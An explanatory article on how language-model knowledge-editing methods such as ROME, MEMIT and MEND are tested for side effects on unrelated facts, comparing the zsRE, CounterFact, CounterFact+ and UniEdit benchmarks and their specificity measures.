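# Side effects of language model edits on unrelated facts: how specificity is tested, measured and guaranteed

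## What an edit should change and what it should leave alone

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is a family of techniques for changing one specific thing a trained language model reproduces, without retraining it. Facts go out of date, training text contains errors, and a model may have memorized private details that its developer later needs to overwrite. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the marathon world record as an example. When another athlete breaks it, the model should give the new name and keep nearly everything else as it was.

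Checking that an edit leaves other facts alone is harder than checking that it changes the intended one. A database keeps each fact in its own record, but according to Zhu and colleagues, a language model spreads each fact over many weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and each weight affects many facts. Editing one fact can therefore alter answers to questions the edit was not meant to affect. Researchers call this damage a side effect or bleed-over, and they call an edit specific if it causes little of it.

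### One edit request

Most papers on model editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Louvre, location, Paris). To test whether a model reproduces the fact, researchers give it a prompt that expresses the subject and relation but leaves out the object, such as "The Louvre is in the city of". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If "Paris" gets the highest probability, the model's answer is Paris.

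An edit request names a subject, a relation and a new object, such as (Louvre, location, Rome), where Rome replaces the original object, Paris. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made this edit to GPT-2-medium, a small model with 355 million weights. They chose a false fact because a model that puts the Louvre in Rome can only have learned that from the edit. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, submitted thousands of requests at a time, requiring that no two give different objects for the same subject and relation.

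Researchers usually judge an edit, such as one that changes the Louvre's location to Rome, on three properties. Efficacy means that the model now answers "Rome" to the edited prompt. Generalization means that it also answers "Rome" when the wording changes, as in "Which city would you visit to see the Louvre?" Specificity means that its behavior stays the same everywhere else, so it still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and gives the same boiling point for water.

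Each of these is trivial to achieve alone. An editor that does nothing has perfect specificity, and a model that outputs "Rome" whatever the prompt has perfect efficacy and generalization. A milder form of the second failure does happen. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained the six-billion-weight model GPT-J further on single false facts and got 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalization. But on neighborhood prompts, which concern other subjects that share the original object, the edited models gave the original object a higher probability than the new one only 10.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model.

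Terminology is inconsistent across papers. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) lists reliability as another name for efficacy and locality as another name for specificity. *MuEdit* (2026) uses "specificity" for the success rate on the edited prompt itself, which nearly all other papers call efficacy. Scoring also varies between datasets. On CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and Bau's group built, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the original one, even if a third word is more probable than both. On zsRE, an older question-answering set, the new object has to be the model's top answer. A high score on CounterFact therefore shows less than the same score on zsRE.

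### Scope and complement

The survey by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, states the goal as a rule with two cases. Write $f$ for the original model, $f'$ for the edited one, $y_e$ for the new answer, and $S$ and $C$ for two sets of inputs. Then

$$f'(x) = y_e \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in } S$$

$$f'(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in } C$$

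$S$ is the scope of the edit, meaning the inputs whose answers should change, and $C$ is its complement, all the other inputs. The second line is the ideal form of specificity, in which the edited model equals the original on every input in $C$.

The rule is shorthand and leaves out two difficulties. First, Yao and colleagues describe the scope as usually containing the edited prompt and its rewordings, and the complement as containing unrelated inputs, but many inputs are neither. "Which river runs past the Louvre?" is related to the edited prompt but doesn't reword it. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) more permissively lets a prediction change if the input "is influenced by one of the revised facts", which would presumably include the river question. (Whether the scope includes consequences is disputed and has its own set of tests.) Second, the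 rule's first line has a single answer, $y_e$. After the edit, the model should answer "no", not "Rome", when asked whether the Louvre is in Paris.

The rule is right to compare the edited model with the original, mistakes included. If GPT-2 puts a provincial museum in the wrong town before the Louvre edit, a perfectly specific edit leaves that answer unchanged. De Cao and colleagues defended this standard because the people running a deployed model may already have analyzed and tested its predictions at length. Many tests of specificity instead count correct answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, took 2,000 such questions from zsRE and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any edit, agreed with the dataset's answer on only about a third of them. On the rest, counting correct answers doesn't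 detect a change from one wrong answer to another.

### Four families of editors

The simplest editor is fine-tuning (FT), which continues ordinary training on the new fact alone. Zhu and colleagues found that the model learns the new fact well, but its accuracy on the other facts falls almost to zero. Their remedy, constrained fine-tuning (FT+L), limits how far any weight can move.

Learned editors use a second neural network, trained in advance on many example edits, to turn a new request into a weight change in one step. KnowledgeEditor (KE), by De Cao and colleagues, was an early example. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which learns to transform the weight change that fine-tuning would make into a better-targeted one.

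Direct weight updates calculate the change with a formula. ROME, from Meng and Bau's group, treats one feed-forward layer of the network as a lookup table and rewrites the entry for one key. The key is an internal vector for the subject, which retrieves what the layer stores about it. MEMIT, which handles many edits at once, spreads the change over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the standard example of a direct weight update. *AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), also restricts the update to directions that a large sample of other facts does not use.

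The last family of methods leaves the original weights unchanged and uses a trigger to activate the edit. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory, and a classifier decides whether a new input is within the scope of any of them. If none matches, the original model answers. T-Patcher adds a neuron for each mistake, which should fire only when that mistake comes up. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), the trigger is an entity's name, and the system replaces the model's internal representation of that entity with a new one. This trigger would fire on sentences about the Louvre's age or its paintings as well as its location, so the design needs an extra training term to keep those other answers unchanged.

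The specificity of methods in this family depends on the trigger. Yao and colleagues measured how often GPT-J's predictions on out-of-scope inputs stayed the same after a CounterFact edit. The rate was 98.9% for SERAC and 8.4% for T-Patcher. MEMIT, which has no trigger and rewrites the weights for every input, scored 97.2%. A method designed to act only where needed can therefore change far more unrelated predictions than one without a trigger.

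Until about 2023, researchers usually tested edits on GPT-J and the GPT-2 models, which are now tiny and outdated. Later work moved to Llama 3 and related models, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) also edited Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. These newer models are still small by current standards.

### Exactly equal, or nearly

Taken literally, the ideal condition requires identical output on every input outside the edit's scope. A trigger-based editor could meet it if its trigger never misfired. An editor that rewrites weights almost never can, because the altered layer processes every input and usually changes the output slightly even on unrelated prompts. For example, the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" might go from 0.800 to 0.799. A change that small doesn't matter, so in practice researchers ask for equality up to a tolerance.

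Editing methods differ in how they limit changes to unrelated facts. Zhu and colleagues started with the requirement that the average loss (the training measure of error) on the unmodified facts rise by at most a small amount $\delta$. Checking this during the edit took a lot of computation, so they replaced it with a limit on the distance between the old and new weights, $\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta$. De Cao and colleagues objected that a minimal change in the weights can produce completely different output on many inputs. They limited the change in output instead, requiring its total over a set of other inputs to stay below a margin $m$. A margin that was too tight at first might leave training with no acceptable solution, so they started with a loose one and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever the editor was succeeding on more than 90% of edits. Mitchell and colleagues dropped the hard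 limit. MEND's training adds the change on unrelated inputs to the quantity it minimizes, so a large enough gain on the edit can outweigh some damage elsewhere.

A tolerance on a total or an average allows the change to be concentrated on a few inputs, whatever the choice of $\delta$ or $m$. If the average change over a thousand inputs is 0.01, every input may have changed by 0.01, or, in the Louvre edit, one input about the Eiffel Tower may have changed by 10 and the other 999 not at all.

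### Measuring how far the output moved

Tests differ in how much of the output they look at. The most lenient checks only that the original object is still more probable than the new one. A stricter test requires the same top answer as before. The strictest compares all the probabilities, and the usual tool for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P(w)$ for the original model's probability that token $w$ comes next, and $P^*(w)$ for the edited model's, it is

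$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

KL divergence can detect side effects that the two easier tests miss. As an invented example, suppose the original model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris at probability 0.80, France at 0.15 and Rome at 0.05, and that the Louvre edit changes these to 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Paris is still the top answer and beats Rome, so neither easier test detects a side effect. But Rome is now eight times as likely, and a user who samples answers from the model would get it two times in five. The KL divergence is $0.80\ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.15\ln(0.15/0.10) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.40)$, or about 0.33.

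KL depends on the order of the two distributions. With the edited model first, the same example gives 0.56. Mitchell et al. and Hoelscher-Obermaier et al. put the original model first, while ROME puts the edited model first in a term that preserves the subject's general identity, so that the Louvre is still a museum after an edit to its location. KL values from different papers are therefore not always comparable. KL also doesn't distinguish harm from harmless rewording. A shift from "Paris" to "France" raises it although both answers are right. Liu et al. define specificity as the deviation between the model before and after the edit, but they use KL only as a baseline for their own measures. KL is still in common use, for instance in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026), which applies it to models that handle images as well as text.

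### The size of "everything else"

The complement contains too many inputs to run any of these measures on all of them. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are $50{,}257^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, different prompts of exactly ten tokens, and the scope of the Louvre edit covers a negligible fraction of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to list, and real prompts are much longer than ten tokens. CounterFact, by comparison, has 82,650 neighborhood prompts across all its edits.

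Testing a random sample of prompts gives only a weak guarantee. If a tester draws 100,000 prompts at random and finds no damage, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Across $10^{47}$ prompts, that still allows $3 \times 10^{42}$ failures. If the failures cluster around a few topics, as bleed-over tends to, a random sample can easily miss them all.

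When Meng and Bau's group fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on zsRE facts, its accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. When they fine-tuned the same model on CounterFact, its score on neighborhood prompts, which are about related subjects, fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. The edits also differed, so the choice of test prompts may not explain the whole gap, but the group concluded that random facts are an insensitive test because damage is most likely on related subjects.

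The choice of sample largely determines what the test can find. De Cao and colleagues acknowledged that they used a finite dataset to stand in for "all other predictions". *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, reports that methods across the field likewise fix in advance which out-of-scope inputs will count. MEND's tests use randomly drawn inputs, while SERAC's include hard cases that resemble the edited prompt.

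Researchers study the side effects of edits in several ways. Some test where they expect trouble, using prompts about similar subjects, prompts that mention the Louvre and then turn to another topic, or questions whose answers should follow from the edit. Others compare full output distributions. A few experiments vary the protected sample, the finite set of texts or facts that an editing method uses to represent everything the edit should leave alone when computing the edit. Whole-model tests run general benchmarks after hundreds or thousands of edits. A proof could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried. The best-known one, for AlphaEdit, covers a sample of preserved facts, typically 100,000 triples drawn from Wikipedia, and Suresh and Hariharan call its guarantee "local to that snapshot".

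## Tests on hand-picked facts about similar subjects

Researchers usually check specificity by questioning the edited model about a list of facts that the edit should leave unchanged. The earliest tests used randomly chosen facts, and many later ones use facts close to the edited one.

### One random fact per edit

De Cao and colleagues were the first to test edits on zsRE. Each record contains a question whose answer the edit changes and a rewording of that question. Mitchell and colleagues added an unrelated question, drawn at random from the same dataset. In one record, the edit sets the date of the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, to 1958. The unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended.

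Meng and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 zsRE records. They measured specificity as the percentage of unrelated questions the edited model answered correctly, instead of by KL divergence. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before any edit. After editing with each of the seven methods they compared, it scored between 23.2% (FT) and 24.9% (KE), with an error margin of half a percentage point each. With ROME it scored 24.2%, the same as before editing.

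Editors differ little on this test, which fits the view of Meng and colleagues that random facts rarely reveal bleed-over. An edit that moves the Louvre to Rome is much more likely to change what the model says about the Musée d'Orsay than what it says about the date of an Australian strike.

The low starting score makes the test even less sensitive, because an edit can't lower the score on a question the model already got wrong. The test can still detect severe damage. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) reprints earlier results in which 10,000 edits to GPT-J with ROME, a method designed for one edit at a time, lowered the score from 27.0% to 0.9%.

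The score can also go up. Gangadhar and Stratos fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 zsRE edits together with reworded prompts and random facts from the dataset's training questions, leaving out the test facts. Accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from 27.0% to 35.6%, presumably because the extra training taught the model to handle questions in this style. But a rise of 8.6 points means that at least 8.6% of the scored answers changed. The edited model got a better specificity score than the unedited one despite these changes, so the score doesn't measure preservation.

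Some papers use a more lenient accuracy score based on teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks whether it predicts the next token. Liu and colleagues split zsRE questions into those that Llama-3-8B-Instruct could answer before any edit and those it couldn't. Under teacher forcing, the model scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on the others. Most of the score evidently comes from completing a name or phrase after being given its beginning.

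zsRE is still in use despite all this. *MuEdit* scores locality as top-answer accuracy on unrelated prompts. *KLOD* (2026), a newer editing method, uses both zsRE and CounterFact, and its appendix adds results without teacher forcing because of the risk of inflated scores.

### How CounterFact picks its neighbors

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to look for damage where they expected it. One of its records moves the headquarters of Gazi University, a Turkish university, from Ankara to Glasgow. They made each record as follows:

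1. Take a true fact, here (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara), from ParaRel, an older collection that comes with hand-written prompt templates for each relation.
2. Pick a false object, here Glasgow, from the objects that appear with the same relation elsewhere in ParaRel.
3. Fill one template with the subject to get the edited prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and two others to get paraphrases.
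4. Search Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same original object, which here means other organizations with headquarters in Ankara.
5. Put those subjects into the templates and sample ten of the resulting prompts.

The ten neighborhood prompts for Gazi University are about nine subjects, including a television news channel, an airline, the Turkish Red Crescent, the national intelligence agency and two football clubs. The Agricultural Bank appears twice in different wordings. Neighbors also recur between records. Ten prompts for each of 21,919 records would make about 219,000, but the dataset's total is 82,650, presumably because edits with the same relation and original object share a pool of neighbors.

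Meng and colleagues said they chose neighbors this way because they expected such subjects to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space. ROME and similar methods change a layer's response to one key, and a subject with a similar key will get some of the same change. If the neighbors do lie close to the edited subject, the neighborhood prompts are a hard test for ROME in particular.

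### Neighborhood Score and Neighborhood Magnitude

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the neighborhood prompts for all the edits in a test. For prompt $p_i$, let $o_i$ be the original object of the edit it belongs to and $o_i^*$ the new object. With $P^*$ for the edited model's probabilities, the two scores are

$$\text{NS} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[P^*(o_i \mid p_i) > P^*(o_i^* \mid p_i)\big]$$

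$$\text{NM} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(P^*(o_i \mid p_i) - P^*(o_i^* \mid p_i)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The Neighborhood Score (NS) is the percentage of prompts for which the original object is still more probable than the new one. The Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) is the average gap between their probabilities, in percentage points.

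Here is how four of the Gazi University prompts might score, with invented probabilities:

| Neighbor | P*(Ankara) | P*(Glasgow) | Counts toward NS? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Red Crescent | 0.30 | 0.01 | yes | +0.29 |
| TRT Haber | 0.12 | 0.02 | yes | +0.10 |
| AnadoluJet | 0.20 | 0.15 | yes | +0.05 |
| Agricultural Bank | 0.04 | 0.10 | no | −0.06 |

Three of the four prompts pass, so NS is 75. The gaps add up to 0.38, so NM is 9.5. If the edit had cut Ankara's probability for AnadoluJet from 0.50 to 0.20, the prompt would still count as a full success for NS, but the drop would affect NM.

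### The 2022 comparison of editors

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records. In the table below, generalization is the percentage of paraphrase prompts on which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the original one. A good editing method scores high in that column and stays close to the unedited model in the other two.

| Editor | Generalization | Neighborhood Score | Neighborhood Magnitude |
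|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| FT | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 |
| FT+L | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 |
| KE | 75.4 | 30.9 | −11.0 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 95.8 | 6.9 | −63.2 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 97.0 | 5.5 | −69.9 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 |

The editors that had looked alike on zsRE now differ by up to 70 points. Most of them trade generalization against specificity. FT applies the new fact to most paraphrases but also to most neighbors, while FT+L leaves the neighbors unchanged but fails on half the paraphrases. FT+L's balance between the two depends on its limit on how much each weight can change, which Meng and colleagues chose after trying several values.

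The standard versions of KE and MEND were trained on Wikipedia text, and Meng and colleagues trained further versions on 10,000 CounterFact records. This made generalization nearly perfect but specificity very poor. After edits with CounterFact-trained MEND, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one on more than nine in ten prompts about other subjects. This is probably because MEND's training penalizes changes only on randomly drawn inputs, not on facts about similar subjects. MEND trained on zsRE scored 24.1% on zsRE's random questions, the same as the standard version, but this kind of failure would hardly show on those questions.

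ROME was the exception, with 96.4% generalization and an NS only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. Its update formula limits the change for a sample of other keys. Results for GPT-J on 2,000 records were similar. ROME and FT+L scored 78.9 and 78.6 on NS, close to the unedited model's 83.0, but FT+L reached 47.9% generalization, compared with 99.1% for ROME. FT's NS fell to 10.3, even though Meng and colleagues had chosen which layer to fine-tune by looking for the best NS.

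ROME's win is less conclusive because the group that built it also built the dataset and used simple fine-tuning baselines. Gangadhar and Stratos later got 87.3% generalization and an NS of 69.0 on GPT-2 XL by training on the object alone rather than the whole sentence and adding to the training data facts that should stay the same. These scores are below ROME's but far above FT's in 2022.

Unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the false object on 21.9% of the neighborhood prompts, and its average margin in favor of the true object was only 5 points. It must have given the true object little probability on many of these prompts. A slight change can reverse a preference with a small margin, so some of the failures probably involve facts the model did not reliably know before the edit.

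### Pierre Curie and Robert Millikan

Meng and colleagues also printed samples of the edited models' text. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. They then prompted the model about Robert Millikan, another physicist. Even before the edit, GPT-2 XL had wrongly called him an astronomer.

After the KE edit, the model wrote that Millikan worked in medicine and had attended medical school. After the MEND edit, it also placed him in medicine, with expertise in the immune system. After fine-tuning, it wrote that he studied physical and biological aspects of the human mind, though the paper attributes this sample to FT in one place and FT+L in another. After the ROME edit, the model still placed him in astronomy and astrophysics.

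The KE and MEND edits spread to Millikan but did not fully change what the models wrote about Curie. Given a reworded prompt about Curie, the KE-edited model still described him as the discoverer of a radioactive element, and the MEND-edited model wrote that he discovered the neutron with another physicist. So an edit with poor specificity can also generalize poorly. The model can associate the new object more strongly with a phrase, here "area of work is", than with the person.

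These are single samples that the researchers selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors happen. The scores in the table are a better measure of that, and for KE and MEND they agree with the samples. The samples do show what a failed neighborhood prompt looks like in running text. The model named the wrong field and then invented a medical education that fitted the error.

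### What the neighborhood prompts can't detect

CounterFact tests unrelated facts that share the edited fact's relation and original object. These are sensible facts to check, but they leave out other places where side effects are likely. After an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, the neighborhood prompts test whether the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They don't test whether it now places a Berlin museum in Rome, because that museum has a different original object. They also leave out the Colosseum, which was already in Rome, and the Louvre's paintings. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, whose prompts mention the edited subject, to cover part of this gap.

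A shared object is also a loose kind of similarity. Gazi University and a football club in Ankara have little in common besides their city. CounterFact was designed on the assumption that such subjects are close inside the model, but some pairs may not be. Some of the ten prompts will then be much easier to pass than others, and an average score does not show this.

The second weakness is that NS and NM compare only two answers and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. In the Curie edit, those answers are physics and medicine. If the edit makes the model call Millikan a biologist instead of an astronomer, the probabilities of physics and medicine may barely change, and the test may record no damage. Liu and colleagues object more generally that the comparison detects only large shifts toward one particular wrong answer. They also found that scores of this kind barely change when an editor protects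 other facts more or less strongly.

They also point to a distortion when the objects are several words long. For example, an edit might change someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After "Massachusetts", a language model gives "Institute of Technology" a high probability whatever the question was. The likelihood of the full name therefore partly measures how familiar the phrase is, and the test can favor one university for reasons unrelated to the person in the prompt.

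Finally, the test covers only facts that someone has entered in a database and written a template for. CounterFact averages 645 records per relation, which works out to 34 relations. A high score is evidence that an edit left facts such as birthplaces, headquarters and professions intact, but it is very little evidence about the model's grammar, its arithmetic or facts that don't fit a template, such as why a treaty failed.

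### Do newer benchmarks choose better?

CounterFact's neighbors are still a standard test in 2026. *MetaKE* (2026) uses them for "fine-grained assessment of collateral changes", and *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports both the two-candidate neighborhood score and top-answer accuracy on unrelated facts.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead picks neighbors with the same subject but a different relation. For an edit that changes the president of the USA, it lists the country's capital, currency, language and continent as facts to preserve. These facts constrain the edit, so testing on them would only show whether the constraints worked.

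In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), a language model writes three questions per edit about the same entity or place. An edit about the UK's head of state might come with questions on British geography or currency. The instructions forbid questions about changes of political office, which could overlap with other edits in the batch, and ask for common knowledge that a model such as Llama-3.1 would probably have before editing. This avoids zsRE's problem of asking about facts the model never knew, but it limits the test to very well-known facts, which are presumably among the hardest for an edit to change.

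Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *UniEdit* by filtering Wikidata down to 29.9 million entities and about 2,400 relations, then sampling 311,142 edits from 25 domains, from astronomy to sports science. For each edit, a program randomly chooses to start from the edit's subject, its relation, its object or a random entity. It then picks a fact containing that element and may extend it into a chain of up to four linked facts, always leaving out the edited fact. A language model rewrites the result as a fill-in-the-blank sentence.

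This gives six kinds of overlap with the edit, including no overlap. One edit says that an 1891 earthquake caused the Neodani Fault in Japan. It comes with a question about the earthquake's coordinates, so the overlap is the edit's object, the earthquake. Another edit names one discoverer of a type of immune cell and comes with a question about what a co-discoverer found, to check whether adding one discoverer has erased another. CounterFact has no prompts designed for either case.

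CounterFact edits replace a known fact with a false one, while UniEdit edits install true and often obscure facts. These facts usually have no well-known original object whose other subjects could serve as neighbors, so UniEdit's tests use the new object. A question that shares only the relation with the edit may be very remote from it. For an edit about who a German poetry collection is dedicated to, the corresponding question is who a Japanese shrine is dedicated to.

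Wider coverage hasn't made the test harder to pass. On UniEdit, fine-tuned GPT-J scored 91.3 out of 100 for locality, against 10.3 on CounterFact's neighbors in 2022. T-Patcher, which had scored 8.4% in the tests by Yao and colleagues, reached 93.2. The edits, settings and scoring all differ, so the gaps reflect more than the choice of benchmark. Still, because plain fine-tuning scores so high on UniEdit, its locality test probably doesn't consist mainly of the facts that fine-tuning damages.

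Several design choices could explain this. A quarter of the starting points are random entities, as in zsRE. Chen and colleagues also found that longer chains don't make the locality questions harder and sometimes make them easier, probably because a complicated sentence has less in common with the edit. Questions that share both relation and object with the edit were an exception, and were harder than those that share only the object. The scoring also accepts an answer if its tokens are among the model's five most probable, so an answer can drop from first to fifth without lowering the score.

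UniEdit improves on zsRE in one respect. Its locality score evidently measures agreement with the model's earlier output rather than with Wikidata, since the unedited model scores 100. A wrong answer would therefore count as a success if the edit left it unchanged. In one printed example, GPT-2 XL was asked for the area of the constellation Cepheus and answered, before any edit, that it was a large, flat plain with a few hills. It gave the same answer word for word after edits with ROME and AlphaEdit.

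The trade-off between locality and generalization also appears on a different benchmark. On Llama-3.1 with eight billion weights, GRACE, which stores edits outside the model and applies them only to closely matching inputs, scored 99.97 for locality. But its generality score was 51.9, compared with 51.8 for the unedited model, so the new facts had hardly spread beyond the edited prompts. SERAC scored 83.7 for generality but lost almost 16 points of locality.

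UniEdit partly fixes the choice of neighbors because it no longer relies on one kind of overlap. Top-five scoring looks beyond two fixed candidates but is still coarse. Coverage is still a problem. Each edit has only one locality question, compared with ten in CounterFact, so only averages over many edits are informative. Together, the locality questions involve 394,889 entities, about 1.3% of those in the filtered database.

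## Tests on prompts that mention the edited subject

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts never name the edited subject, but people asking about an edited subject such as the Louvre will usually name it. Researchers who tested prompts that name the subject found far more damage than the neighborhood prompts show.

### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found the problem by trying prompts by hand on a GPT-2-medium model that they had edited with ROME to move the Louvre to Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before the prompt "Obama was born in", the model completed it with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". They called these unwanted associations "loud facts".

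The group built CounterFact+ to measure how common loud facts are. It puts the edit statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. For example, one edit in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and one of its neighborhood prompts is "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ changes this to "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer is still French.

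The table shows Neighborhood Scores for GPT-J after single edits, as fractions of 1. The FT+L edits changed a single layer.

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall | Fall beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| FT+L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

On CounterFact, models edited with any of the three editors score within 0.04 of the unedited model. When the edit statement precedes the prompt, the ROME-edited model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the correct one on two-thirds of prompts.

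The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, so the edits can't have caused the whole fall. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, the tendency to repeat an answer that has just appeared in the prompt. "English" comes only a few words before the model has to name Montesquieu's language. Subtracting the unedited model's fall of 0.20 from an edited model's fall gives a rough estimate of the edit's effect, which is about five times as large for ROME as for FT+L.

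The subtraction assumes that recency bias lowers the scores of edited and unedited models by the same amount. This may be wrong, because "The Louvre is in Rome" contradicts what the unedited model learned but agrees with the edit. But comparing ratios instead of differences ranks the models in the same order. The unedited model keeps 76% of its CounterFact score, FT+L keeps 68%, MEMIT 49% and ROME 42%.

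The new test also reverses the ranking of the editors. For both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scores best on CounterFact and FT+L scores best on CounterFact+. The gap is even wider on GPT-2 XL, where ROME falls from 0.76 to 0.14 and FT+L from 0.71 to 0.38. But FT+L carried the new fact over to fewer than half of the paraphrases in the 2022 comparison, and an editor that applies a fact in few contexts has fewer chances to apply it in the wrong ones. FT+L's higher score on CounterFact+ therefore doesn't make it the better editor overall.

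The edited fact can end up in the prompt during a chatbot conversation. If a chatbot tells a user where the Louvre is, that statement stays in the conversation and precedes its next answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test conversations, which they list as a limitation.

### Asking for another fact about the same subject

Every CounterFact+ prompt contains both the edited subject and the new object, so either could cause a failure. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, added a test that leaves out the new object. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is". They found that edited models tend to give the new object even here, answering "New York" instead of a color.

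Their Relation Score (RS) measures how often this doesn't happen. For each edit with subject $s$ and new object $o^*$, they take an unrelated relation $r'$, such as color, and its true object $o'$. With $P^*$ for the edited model's probabilities and $n$ test prompts,

$$\text{RS} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[P^*(o'_i \mid s_i, r'_i) > P^*(o_i^* \mid s_i, r'_i)\big]$$

They also used prompts in the style of CounterFact+ and called the result the Distract Neighborhood Score (DNS).

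Some facts about a subject may reasonably change with the edit. If an edit changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from Germany to Canada, a model might also place his birth in Canada without contradiction, but the edit gives no reason for his gender to change. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 remove test questions about facts that could reasonably change, which left 1,683 edits, drawn in equal parts from CounterFact and a similar collection of false facts.

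| Model | Neighborhood Score | Relation Score | Distract Neighborhood Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B), unedited | 87.2 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B), ROME | 82.2 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B), MEMIT | 82.5 | 17.4 | 30.6 |

The Distract Neighborhood Scores for GPT-J are close to the CounterFact+ results despite the different test set. The Relation Scores are worse. The model only has to assign the right color a higher probability than a city to pass the question about the tower's color, but after a ROME edit GPT-J fails 88% of such questions. On these prompts it gives the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%.

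Llama 3 is newer than GPT-J and has more factual knowledge. When the prompt begins with the edit statement, a ROME edit lowers Llama 3's score on questions about other subjects by 12 points, compared with 32 for GPT-J. But the edit still lowers Llama 3's Relation Score by 63 points.

The problem also occurs with methods outside the ROME family. On GPT-J, the Relation Score was 24.5 for MEND, which uses a learned editor, and 25.2 for WISE, which stores edits in a side memory and has a gate that controls when that memory is used. Such a gate does not help much if it opens whenever the subject appears.

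Wang and colleagues also put the edit statement in front of questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, and concluded that this lowers performance. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, whose accuracy fell from 76.5% to 64.7% after edits with PMET, a variant of MEMIT. Accuracy changed by about one point or less for GPT-J and Llama 3. PIQA asks the model to choose between two ways to do a household task, so "New York" is rarely a plausible answer, which may explain the difference.

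Like the Neighborhood Score, the Relation Score compares only two candidate answers, so it can miss changes to other answers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, Relation Specificity Accuracy. It is the percentage of questions about the subject's other attributes for which the model's top answer stays the same after the edit.

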